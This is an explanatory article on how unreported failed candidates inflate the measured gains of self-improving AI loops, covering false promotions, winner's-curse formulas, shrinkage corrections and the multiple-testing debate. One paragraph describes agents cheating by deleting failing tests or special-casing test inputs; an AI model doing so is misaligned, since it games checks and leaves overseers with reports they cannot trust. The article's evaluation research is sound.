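# Counting every attempted change: how unreported failures inflate the gains of self-improving systems

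## What happens when only the winning change is reported?

A self-improving system is an AI system that changes part of itself, measures whether the change helped, and keeps the changes that did. It can change the instructions that a language model follows, the tools the model can call, the notes it stores between tasks, or the code that connects these. Developers usually summarize the result with one number, which is how many points higher the final version scores than the original.

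The reported gain tends to be too high, even when everyone involved is honest. The system tries many changes, every measurement contains some luck, and the change with the best score has usually had more than its share. That luck does not carry over to new tasks. A reader who hears only about the winning change cannot separate the luck from the improvement, because doing so requires the results of the changes that lost.

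### The loop

Self-improving systems differ a great deal in what they change, but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that they share a keep-if-better step. Spelled out, the loop runs like this:

1. A proposer, often the same language model that the loop is trying to improve, writes one or more changed versions. Each of these is a *candidate*. The version in use at that moment is the *incumbent*.
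2. The loop runs every candidate on a set of tasks and records a score. The tasks are the *selection set*, and one scoring of one candidate is a *trial*.
3. The loop compares the best candidate with the incumbent.
4. If the candidate scored higher, it replaces the incumbent, which is a *promotion*. Otherwise the loop rejects it.
5. The next round starts from the surviving version, often with earlier results in front of the proposer.

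Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, studied close to the smallest possible self-improving loop. The agent is a small language model that solves school arithmetic problems, and only its system prompt, the instructions it reads before each problem, can change. In each round, a second language model suggests one edit, which can add, rewrite or delete an instruction, or merge two. The agent then works through the same 40 problems with the edited prompt, and under the usual rule the loop keeps the edit if the score went up. Shawn used 120 other problems only to check whether each edit the loop kept had really helped. These form a *fresh test set*, meaning data that had no influence on the search.

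A *false promotion* is a promotion that brings no real improvement. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the term precisely. Let V(A) be the average score that system A would get over every task of the kind it is meant for. Promoting candidate B over incumbent A is false if V(B) − V(A) is zero or less, though a developer who cares only about sizeable gains can set the bar higher. Nobody can observe V directly, so researchers estimate it on a fresh test set, and the estimate has its own error. An accuracy of 50% on 120 problems has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and Shawn therefore treats the verdicts on single edits as estimates.

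### Twenty equal prompts

Suppose a prompt-editing agent is known from long use to solve half of the problems it is meant for. Its proposer writes twenty new prompts, none of which changes the agent's long-run success rate. The loop scores each prompt on 100 problems. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of five points, so few are exactly 50. One prompt gets 44, another 53, and the best gets 58. The developer announces that the system has made itself eight points better, but the true improvement is zero, even though every score was reported accurately.

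A careful reader might run a significance test on the announced result. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, and a result that passes this threshold when no effect exists is a false positive. If the developer had picked a single prompt before any scoring, the probability of it scoring 58 or more by luck would be about 0.067. That narrowly misses the threshold, and many people would find it encouraging. But the developer picked this prompt after scoring twenty. If the scores vary independently, the probability that at least one of the twenty reaches 58 by luck is 1 − 0.933²⁰, or about 0.75.

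The reader therefore needs the *denominator*, the total number of trials. If the developer had written one prompt and scored it once, the announcement would read the same, and 58% would be a fair estimate of what the prompt can do. Because the developer also tried nineteen equally good prompts and reported only the best score, the right estimate is 50%.

Even the denominator does not settle the matter, because the reader also has to know how widely the scores spread. Imagine twenty prompts again, with a best score of 58 again, but this time the scores average 39 and have a standard deviation of ten points instead of five. Squared, that is a variance of 100, of which luck on 100 problems explains only about 25. The remaining 75 must come from real differences between the prompts. Hu and Tang give the rule for this situation, on the assumption that real effects and errors both follow bell curves: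 the fraction of the winner's lead over the average of its round that is real equals the real variance divided by the total variance. Here that is three quarters. The winner leads the average by 19 points, about 14 of them should hold up on new problems, and the best estimate of its true accuracy is 53%. So a score of 58 can stand for a true 58%, 50% or 53%, and the information that decides between them is in the scores of the losers. (How far luck lifts the best score as the number of trials grows has a known formula, which comes later.)

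One way around unreported failures is to score the winner on a fresh test set. That score estimates the winner's true performance no matter how many candidates were tried, as long as the search never uses the fresh data. In the trading research system that *AQuA* (2026) describes, the agent sees only scores on a slice of data that the developers fixed in advance. Where there is a final test period, the system scores the frozen configuration on it once and never returns the result to the agent. If a developer instead tries ten finished systems on the test set and publishes the best, the test set becomes a second selection set.

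### Announced gains and real ones

The two kinds of score can differ widely. Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, improve an instruction for sorting questions by type. The instruction already worked well, so there was little room to improve it. With a selection set of only 16 questions, the loop's own scores rose by an average of 12.5 points over four runs, while accuracy on 600 fresh questions fell by 2.2. With 256 selection questions, the loop's scores rose by 5.4 points and accuracy on the fresh questions rose by 4.3. Four runs is a small sample, but after Hu and Tang added four more, the average overstatement across all eight was 16.3 points with the small set and 1.4 with the large one.

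People can run the same selection by hand. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private variants of a model there and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To test the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference is well within chance, but a company that can publish only the higher score still benefits from it. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

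*Regimes* (2026) describes an improvement loop that promoted five changes in a row in one run. The best change had a measured accuracy gain of 0.09, but the last two were effectively promoted by chance, and accuracy rose by only 0.01 over the whole run. The paper reports 0.01 as the result because quoting the best promotion "would be selection on the outcome."

### Where false promotions come from

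The twenty prompts illustrate only one route to a false promotion. Sun and colleagues distinguish three:

1. Picking the best of several candidates within a round favours those whose scores luck has raised.
2. Testing over many rounds gives the loop many chances to make an error, so the probability of at least one error grows.
3. Proposals that depend on earlier scores can come to fit the particular tasks in the selection set, and those same tasks then decide whether to promote them.

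Picking the best change and testing repeatedly would cause errors even if the loop drew new tasks for every round. Basing proposals on earlier scores causes errors because the loop reuses its tasks, and counting the trials may not be enough to correct for that. Shawn says the agent "*p-hacks itself*", and compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever comes out significant.

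Sun and colleagues measured how often false promotions happen in a loop that rewrites a program for predicting forest cover from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes, and the loop promoted the one with the largest gain on 2,000 reused examples, if there was a gain. Over 30 runs, it made 75 false promotions, nearly a fifth of all the changes it accepted. The final programs were still about 7 points better on average on fresh data than the program they started from. But false promotions make the record of which changes helped less reliable, which matters to anyone who copies a single promoted change into another system.

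None of the three involves cheating. An agent that can edit its own tests may cheat by deleting the ones it fails, or by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) cites work that documents such behaviour in language models. Cheating makes the score an incorrect measurement, whereas with selection luck each score correctly measures what happened on those tasks, and the error comes from treating the best one as typical.

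Leaked data is another separate fault, and trading offers the clearest example. Traders judge a strategy by a *backtest*, a simulation of how it would have done on past prices. They usually summarize the result as a *Sharpe ratio*, which is the strategy's mean return above a safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return, generally on a yearly basis. A strategy that beats the safe rate by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a strategy that used future prices. Its Sharpe ratio was an absurd 35, yet it passed both of the statistical tests for selection luck that Gencay applied. Those tests check whether a lucky draw from many attempts could explain the score, but a strategy that uses future prices wins in every stretch of the backtest without luck. A full count of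 failed candidates therefore does not protect against leaked data. Gencay prevented leaks by denying the agent access to every feature that looks ahead.

### Older versions of the problem

Reporting only the winning change is an example of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a selection while ignoring those that did not. Fund companies close their losing funds or merge them into others, so the funds on sale today have a better average record than all the funds that investors ever bought. In science, journals prefer positive findings and null results stay unpublished, so the literature reports more effects than actually exist.

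The science writer Martin Gardner described the mechanism in a thought experiment. A hundred psychology professors each test a subject for telepathy. Most find nothing and stop. The few whose subjects score well continue, most of those subjects fail in later sessions, and eventually one professor is left whose subject has scored high in six or seven sessions in a row. That professor doesn't know about the other ninety-nine attempts and writes an enthusiastic paper, which may be accurate in every detail.

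In finance, this problem is called data snooping. A researcher tries many trading rules on the same price history and publishes the one that happened to fit. Financial economists worked out corrections for this years before language models could trade, which is why much of the useful mathematics comes from backtesting.

Automation makes the problem larger because it raises the number of trials and hides them. A person who tries strategies by hand sees the failures, but Gençay notes that an agent that proposes, tests and revises in a loop performs dozens of backtests before its operator sees a single number. Each search in Gençay's later paper ran through a hundred candidates. The counts are even higher outside trading. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to speed up the training of a small language model, and in two days it ran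 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy disclosed the total number of experiments and also applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. This is some evidence that the changes as a group were more than luck, though it doesn't show that each one helped. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same software overnight on company data and announced a 19% gain after 37 experiments, but Kahn's article gives no result on fresh data for that gain.

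A computer can keep a complete count of trials, which a person working from memory rarely does. In Gencay's system, every strategy the agent composes must pass through a single evaluation program, which records it in a *trial ledger* even if it fails, so no backtest goes unrecorded.

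## How far can selection alone raise the best score?

The best of the twenty equal prompts scored 58, eight points above its true rate. This is not unusual, since the best of twenty such prompts scores about 59 on average. The size of the typical overstatement depends on the noise in each score and the number of candidates. The share of the winner's lead that is real depends on how much the candidates truly differ.

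### When every candidate is equally good

Suppose that N candidates share the same true success rate. Each score equals that rate plus an independent error from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Dividing the errors by σ gives N draws from the standard normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of one. The loop picks the candidate with the largest error, so the winning score exceeds the true rate by an average of σ times the expected largest of N draws.

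Gençay uses a close approximation to that expected maximum, which comes from the deflated Sharpe ratio, a correction for trading backtests:

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The constant e is about 2.718, and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577. The formula takes three steps to derive:

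1. Let u = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). Each draw exceeds u with probability 1/N, so on average one of the N draws lands above it. This makes u a first guess at the largest draw.
2. Let s be the distance from u up to Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)). Over that distance, the chance that a draw lands still higher falls by a factor of e. Far out in the tail, it keeps falling by roughly that factor with each further step of length s. The expected number of draws above u + ts is therefore about e⁻ᵗ, and the probability that no draw lands there is about exp(−e⁻ᵗ).
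3. That expression describes the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for maxima, and its mean is γ. The largest draw therefore averages about u + γs, which rearranges into K(N).

A cruder version is √(2 ln N), which comes from setting the approximate tail probability exp(−x²/2) equal to 1/N. It shows how slowly the maximum grows but always overstates its value. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03.

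The last column of the table applies the exact values to a benchmark of 100 tasks on which every candidate has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of one score is again five percentage points, or √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100).

| Candidates (N) | K(N) | Exact expected maximum | √(2 ln N) | Average false gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 9.3 |
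| 100 | 2.53 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 16.2 |

A developer who tries 100 worthless changes and keeps the best one can expect to report a gain of about 12.5 points. The first ten candidates produce most of this gain, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than four points. A rough count of trials is therefore nearly as useful as an exact one. A developer who ran 200 trials but remembers only 100 will underestimate the false gain by about 1.2 points, while one who reports only the winner accounts for none of it.

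These figures assume that nobody used earlier scores to write later candidates, which can make the inflation grow faster.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated searches in which every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and was scored on 500 questions. The best candidate's score overstated its accuracy by 1.5 points when the search tried three candidates, 3.1 when it tried ten and 4.0 when it tried fifty. They also compared two equally good systems, each reporting its best candidate. When both tried three candidates, the first system came out ahead about half the time, as it should. When the first tried fifty and the second still tried three, the first won 94% of the comparisons, so a ranking built on such scores partly reflects how many candidates each system tried.

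### Why shared tasks shrink the inflation

Independent errors would have given somewhat larger numbers in that simulation, about 1.9 points for the best of three and 4.9 for the best of fifty. The difference is partly because the candidates all answered the same questions. If a selection set happens to contain easy questions, every score goes up, which doesn't help any one candidate win.

The error in a score therefore has a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to each one. If the scores of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the specific part has standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), and only this part can put one candidate ahead of another. At a correlation of 0.8, the best of 100 candidates in the benchmark example shows a false gain of about 5.6 points instead of 12.5. Trading strategies can overlap even more. Gençay found that a hundred trials in one search behaved like six to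 eight independent ones, for which the expected maximum is only about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations.

Shared tasks also make it easier to tell two versions apart. A paired comparison runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and compares their results task by task. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, add nothing to the measured gain. Hu and Tang give the variance of the measured gain on n new tasks as (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the fraction of tasks on which the two versions get different results and Δ is the true difference in accuracy.

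If two prompts each have a 50% success rate and run on separate sets of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If both run on the same 100 tasks and typically differ on ten of them, the standard deviation falls to 3.2 points. Using the same tasks adds no extra work, since the loop has to score the candidate anyway.

Pairing still leaves too much noise when the selection set is very small. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the variance per task was roughly 0.03 to 0.2. With 16 tasks, a paired comparison therefore has a standard deviation of 4 to 11 points, which is larger than the effect of most of the changes. Between 44% and 60% of the remaining variance came from the individual candidate, and the rest came from the incumbent's luck on those tasks, which affects every comparison in the round equally.

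### The chance of at least one false positive

Some developers run a significance test before they accept a change. Suppose each test has a false-positive rate of α, usually 0.05. As with the twenty prompts, N independent tests of worthless candidates all avoid a false positive with probability (1 − α)ᴺ. The probability of at least one, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, is therefore

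1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

With α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive is about 51% after 14 independent tests of changes that have no effect, and over 99% after 100. Positive correlation between the scores lowers this probability, but in few searches are the scores correlated enough to bring it back near 5%.

The winner of a long search usually passes a significance test easily. The best score among 100 equally good candidates averages 2.5 standard errors above the true value, and a single result that high has a p-value of about 0.006.

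A loop that promotes any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent does even worse, because it applies no test. If the incumbent and N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, each of the N + 1 versions is equally likely to get the highest score. Ignoring ties, the loop then promotes a candidate with probability N/(N + 1). With ten candidates in a round, the chance of a false promotion is 91%.

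### When candidates really differ

Real candidates differ in true value, and the search is meant to find the better ones. Suppose their true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and each score still carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. The observed scores then have variance τ² + σ², so the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is √(τ² + σ²) × K(N).

How much of that lead is real? The earlier rule, that the real fraction equals the real variance divided by the total variance, follows from ordinary regression. Call a candidate's observed lead x, and let it be the sum of a true lead t and an error. The best prediction of t from x is a straight line through zero whose slope is the covariance of t and x divided by the variance of x. The error is unrelated to t, so the covariance is just τ², and the slope is

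τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The prediction holds for every candidate, whatever its score, including the winner. Animal breeders have long used the same relation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

With τ = 2 points, σ = 5 points and 100 candidates, the winner's measured score is about 13.5 points above the average. The real fraction is 4/29, or 14%, so about 1.9 of those points are real, and the measured lead is about seven times the true lead. Selection still helps, because a candidate picked at random would have a true lead of zero on average. With perfect measurement, the same search would have found a candidate 5 points better than the average.

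The next table varies the number of candidates and the number of tasks, with τ fixed at 2.

| Candidates | Tasks per candidate | Observed lead | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 400 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 5.9 | 4.3 |

Trying ten times as many candidates raises the announced gain by four points but improves the system by only half a point. Testing on four times as many tasks uses less of the budget and improves the system by 1.3 points, but it lowers the announced gain from 13.5 points to 8.0. A developer who judges a search by its best score will therefore tend to spend the budget on more candidates, even though more tasks would improve the system more.

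The calculations so far compare the winner with the average candidate, which may be worse than the incumbent. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version in use, and the average effect was negative in every setting. Suppose the average candidate in the example is three points worse than the incumbent. The winner then appears 10.5 points better than the incumbent but is actually about one point worse. Under these assumptions, a candidate would have to score nearly 19 points above the incumbent to be more likely than not an improvement.

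Selection can inflate the score even with only one candidate. If a change makes the system five points worse and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of five points, the change will still outscore the incumbent 16% of the time. In those cases, it will appear to improve the system by an average of 2.6 points.

Hu and Tang checked the shrinkage rule on rewrites that they had also scored on 600 fresh questions. They picked the winner of each round on a small part of those questions and measured its lead on the rest. When they used 16 questions to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its lead was real, depending on the model and the task. Across all nine settings and all selection set sizes, the predicted fraction differed from the observed fraction by 0.064 on average. The prediction tended to be too high where a few rewrites had failed disastrously, because such failures make the rewrites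 look very different from one another even when those near the top are almost equal. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a bell curve cut the average error to 0.034.

A loop can make this correction from its own records by setting τ² to the variance within a round that noise does not explain, as in the earlier example. In one of Hu and Tang's checks with 16 questions, the winners' measured leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and after shrinkage they were within 0.6 points of the truth. The calculation requires every candidate's task-by-task results from the round, and an estimate from one short run is imprecise.

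### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell described this effect, known as the *winner's curse*, in a 1971 paper on competitive bidding among oil companies. Several companies estimate how much oil lies under a tract, and their estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so it tends to win the tracts whose value it has overestimated.

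In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler extended the winner's curse from auctions to ordinary decisions. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even without rival bidders and even if each estimate was unbiased on its own. A self-improving loop is in this position, although most writers on language models use "winner's curse" for both cases.

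The *optimizer's curse* doesn't depend on the bell curve. The winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, which on average equals that candidate's true value. The winner's true value can't be higher than that. On average, the winning score is therefore at least as high as the winner's true value, and it is strictly higher whenever luck can change which candidate wins.

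Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and the slope τ²/(τ² + σ²) does this when true values follow a bell curve. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) deals with true values that follow some other distribution. If f(x) is the density of all observed scores, the corrected value of a score x is

x + σ² × (d/dx) ln f(x)

The last factor is the slope of the logarithm of f at x. Near the top of the range, high scores become rarer as x increases, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the score. When f is a bell curve, the formula reduces to the shrinkage rule. In the example, the slope at a lead of 13.5 points is −13.5/29, and multiplying it by 25 gives a correction of −11.6 points, which leaves the same 1.9. The formula can be used without knowing τ or assuming a shape for the true values, because f can be estimated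 by fitting a smooth curve to all the observed scores. The estimate is least reliable at the extreme end of the range, where the winner is, because few scores lie there to fit the curve.

### Corrections for language-model benchmarks

A public leaderboard includes the losing models' scores, and *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate how much luck inflates the top score. The method is a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new data by resampling the existing data. It draws a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, with repeats allowed, ranks all models on that sample, and records how far the winner's score there exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess over thousands of samples, rescaled for their smaller number of tasks, estimates the inflation. Each sample keeps all models' results on a task together, so the estimate accounts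 for the correlation that shared tasks create.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50. Inflation among closely matched models shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, had 173 entries in a February 2026 snapshot. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the correction lowers by 0.9 points to 78.3%. The formula for equal candidates with independent errors fits this leaderboard poorly, because most entries are far too weak to compete for first place and the strong ones are scored on the same tasks. It would predict an inflation of nearly five points for 173 entries. Even 0.9 points is large for this leaderboard, since seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025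 were smaller than that.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the top score's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. But the method cannot account for variants that a company tested privately and never published.

Zhang and colleagues address the case where one developer has searched through many prompts. After the search ends, their procedure, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of the surviving candidates. It then randomly splits a separate pool of questions, which the search did not use, into two halves. It uses one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets and scores the candidates on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. The weights vary smoothly with the scores, so a candidate with a better score gets more weight but not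 all of it.

The weights are smooth because picking a single winner makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable when two candidates are nearly tied. A tiny change in the data can then switch the winner, and the intervals ignore that source of variation. In simulations with two candidates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the procedure picked a single winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with smooth weights.

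Zhang and colleagues then tried SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. The shortlists held six or ten candidates, and each pool had more than 1,100 questions. The best candidate's score on the pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

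That comparison favors SIREN because the reference value is the performance of the smooth weighting rule, not that of the best candidate. The setting used makes the weights almost equal (about 52% and 48% for two candidates that score 30% and 20%), so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist, and a winner can exceed it by being better as well as by being lucky. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own rule. In that comparison, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both methods were right equally often about whether the search had improved on the default prompt. Luck seems to have added little in these experiments, which is plausible with so many questions and such short lists. The large overstatements come from loops that choose among many candidates on a few dozen tasks.

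## Why should failed candidates affect belief in the winner?

The corrections described so far lower the winner's score because of what happened to other candidates. Some statisticians think this is a mistake. Suppose two teams start from the same agent, which solves half of its problems. One team writes a single new prompt, and the agent then solves 65 problems out of 100. The other team writes a thousand prompts, and the best of them also scores 65. Suppose also that the two prompts are identical and the agent solves the same 65 problems with each. These statisticians argue that the other 999 prompts, which nobody will ever use, cannot make the winning prompt any worse.

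The dispute is over what an observer should believe about the winning prompt's true success rate, since failed candidates cannot change the rate itself. Statisticians had the same dispute over drug trials and crop varieties long before prompts existed.

### How easily could the search have produced a 65?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks the two teams should believe different things. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data that agree with a hypothesis are evidence for it only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed it if it were false.

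Both teams' data agree equally well with the hypothesis that the new prompt beats 50%. But the team with one prompt ran a test that a worthless prompt would almost certainly have failed, since such a prompt has only a 0.18% chance of scoring 65 or more. The team with a thousand prompts ran a search that would probably have turned up a 65 even if every prompt were worthless. If the scores vary independently, the chance that at least one of a thousand worthless prompts reaches 65 is 83%.

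The argument holds even though the losers are different candidates, because the larger team would have announced any prompt that scored 65. *Tour III Auditing* (2018), a chapter of Mayo's book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, borrows an example from a reference manual for lawyers. Ten heads in the first ten tosses of a coin suggest that the coin is biased, but a run of ten heads somewhere in a few thousand tosses is expected from a fair coin. The other tosses had no effect on those ten, but they change how strongly the run supports the conclusion that the coin is biased.

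The same chapter puts a fictional drug company boss, Dr. Hack, on trial. His drug showed no significant benefit on any of ten outcomes chosen in advance, so he had an analyst keep dividing the data until one subgroup of patients looked better, and he reported only that result. His defenders say that his intention to keep looking is irrelevant to what the data show. Mayo replies that Hack claims to have found a result that would be unlikely if the drug did nothing, but his method easily produces such results even when a drug does nothing.

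A more serious objection is that error rates describe a method's performance over many uses, while the team has to judge one prompt today. Mayo answers that the team doesn't have to wait for a long run, because it can simulate its search on worthless prompts and count how often the result is a 65. If it nearly always is, the search had almost no ability to show that the prompts were worthless, including on the one occasion the team used it. Mayo infers from the method's poor performance that the evidence in this particular case is weak. Her argument depends on that inference, which her opponents reject.

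### The case against adjusting

*Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) credits Rothman (1990), *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, with the clearest objection. Rothman was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, where his view has been influential. He points out that a test with a 5% false-positive rate has that rate for each true null hypothesis, whether the researcher tests one or a billion. Researchers who run more tests make more mistakes only because they have more chances to make them. Rothman argues that adjusting for this assumes chance is the first explanation for everything we observe, whereas empirical science presupposes that nature follows regular laws. The adjustment also makes researchers miss real effects.

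Most critics of adjustment have in mind the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* objects that the meaning of a finding then depends on how many other tests the researcher ran. It recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they performed and why, so even someone who opposes adjustments can want a complete record of trials.

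Rothman is right about any prompt the team names in advance. Prompt 412 has a 0.18% chance of reaching 65 by luck, whatever happens to the other 999. But the team announced whichever prompt scored highest, and if all 1,000 are worthless, the top one reaches 65 in 83% of searches. The complaint about chance as the universal explanation is weaker still because, as Frane points out, the Bonferroni correction controls the probability of a false positive even when only some of the null hypotheses are true.

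However, the Bonferroni correction can also reject good prompts. With a thousand prompts, the threshold is 0.00005, and a prompt has to score at least 70 to pass it. A good prompt with a true success rate of 60% would do that only about 2.5% of the time.

### The selection paradox

Many Bayesians have a deeper objection to adjusting. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible value. Rescaling the result gives the posterior. Under the *likelihood principle*, which these Bayesians accept, the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data. Mayo's 83% is a probability of results that might have happened, most of which didn't, so they leave it out of the calculation. The epidemiologist Steven Goodman, whom Mayo quotes, wrote that adjusting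 evidence for considerations unrelated to the data "defies scientific sense."

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out, to his own discomfort, that the posterior for a given candidate is the same whether the researcher picked it in advance or because it scored highest, since the posterior already takes all the data into account. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, demonstrated this by simulating drugs whose true effects have a variance of 1 and whose measurements have an error variance of 4. With these variances, the shrinkage rule estimates the true effect as a fifth of the measured one. In 500 runs Senn drew one of ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he took the drug with the highest measurement. When he fitted a line predicting the true effect from the measured effect, the slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. Winners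 had higher measurements, so shrinkage reduced their estimates more, but winning made no difference between drugs with the same measurement.

Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, traces the paradox to the prior. Anyone who specifies an exact mean and variance for the distribution of true effects is claiming about as much knowledge of it as they would get from measuring thousands of drugs with enormous samples, so nine more noisy measurements add nothing to that knowledge. Senn remarks that a prior can be vague about one drug's effect and still be "infinitely informative" about itself.

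The other drugs' results start to matter once the Bayesian is unsure how good this class of drugs is, and they can either lower or raise the estimate of the winner's effect. In Senn's worked example, the winner measures 3, the others average 1, and the prior expectation for the class is 0. Taken alone, the winner has an estimated true effect of 2. If all drugs in the class share one unknown true effect, Senn's formula lowers this estimate to 1.6 when there is one other drug, 1.3 when there are four and 1.0 when there are 99. But if drugs within the class differ a lot, the estimate rises slightly above 2, because the others' average of 1 suggests that the class is better than the prior expectation of 0.

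### The two teams again

A simplified version of the prompt example shows when the number of candidates matters to a Bayesian. Suppose every new prompt is either worthless, with a true rate of 50%, or good, with a true rate of 60%. A score of 65 is 57 times as likely from a good prompt as from a worthless one. If the teams know that one in twenty of their proposer's prompts is good, each team's winner has a 75% chance of being good, which is Dawid's result.

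Usually nobody knows what share of a proposer's prompts are good. Suppose instead that the proposer is equally likely to be strong, with 10% of its prompts good, or weak, with 0.1% good. On average, about one prompt in twenty is still good. The table shows what happens when the best score is 65.

| Candidates tried | Chance that worthless candidates alone reach 65 | Winner is good, share of good prompts known | Winner is good, proposer strong or weak |
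|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 75% | 75% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 75% | 72% |
| 100 | 16% | 75% | 52% |
| 200 | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 75% | 5% |

The last column falls because a strong proposer would have done better. Out of a thousand of its prompts, about twenty would have scored 65 or more, and the best would probably have scored over 70. So if the best score is only 65, the proposer is almost certainly weak, and a weak proposer's prompt that scores 65 is good only about 5% of the time. With twenty prompts the effect is small, because the best of twenty from a strong proposer often scores near 65.

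This calculation respects the likelihood principle. Let f(x) be the probability that one candidate scores x, and F(x) the probability that it scores x or less. Ignoring ties, the probability that the best of N candidates scores x is

N × f(x) × F(x)^(N−1)

If the teams know the share of good prompts, the factors N and F(x)^(N−1) are the same whether the winner is good or worthless, so they cancel and the posterior doesn't depend on N. If the share is unknown, F(x)^(N−1) is much smaller for a strong proposer than for a weak one, so the likelihood depends on the number of trials, and a Bayesian who leaves that number out discards data.

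### When the team discloses the losers, and when it doesn't

The table uses only the best score and the number of trials, but the losers' scores provide further evidence about the winner. With 100 candidates and a best score of 65, the winner has a 52% chance of being good. If the team also reveals that seven other prompts scored between 60 and 64, the probability rises to about 80%, because a strong proposer should produce several prompts in that range. If only two others scored in that range, the probability drops to about 17%.

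If the team reports only its best score, the reader has to guess how many prompts it tried. Suppose the reader thinks one prompt and a thousand are equally likely, and assumes the team would have published its best score whatever it was. A best score of 65 is over 30 times as likely with a thousand prompts as with one, so the reader should suspect a long search and give the winner only a 7% chance of being good. If the team really tried just one prompt and had reported that, the chance would have been 75%.

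Even with a fully known prior, a Bayesian has to allow for selection when the unreported results measure the same thing as the reported one. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, imagines 200 measurements of a single drug, split at random into ten groups of twenty. The researcher reports only the group with the highest average, but the other nine are also direct evidence about the drug's effect. A developer who runs one prompt ten times and publishes only the best run is making the same kind of selection.

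Both sides therefore need data on the failed candidates. On Mayo's argument, we can't say how probable a score of 65 was without knowing how many trials there were and how strongly their scores were correlated. The Bayesian needs the failed candidates' scores to learn what sort of candidates the proposer writes.

### Is a penalty the right response?

The two camps still disagree about how to use this information. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, would replace the penalty with a multilevel model, which shrinks all the effect estimates at once and uses the same data to estimate how much the effects vary. A Bonferroni correction instead leaves each estimate unchanged and widens its margin of error.

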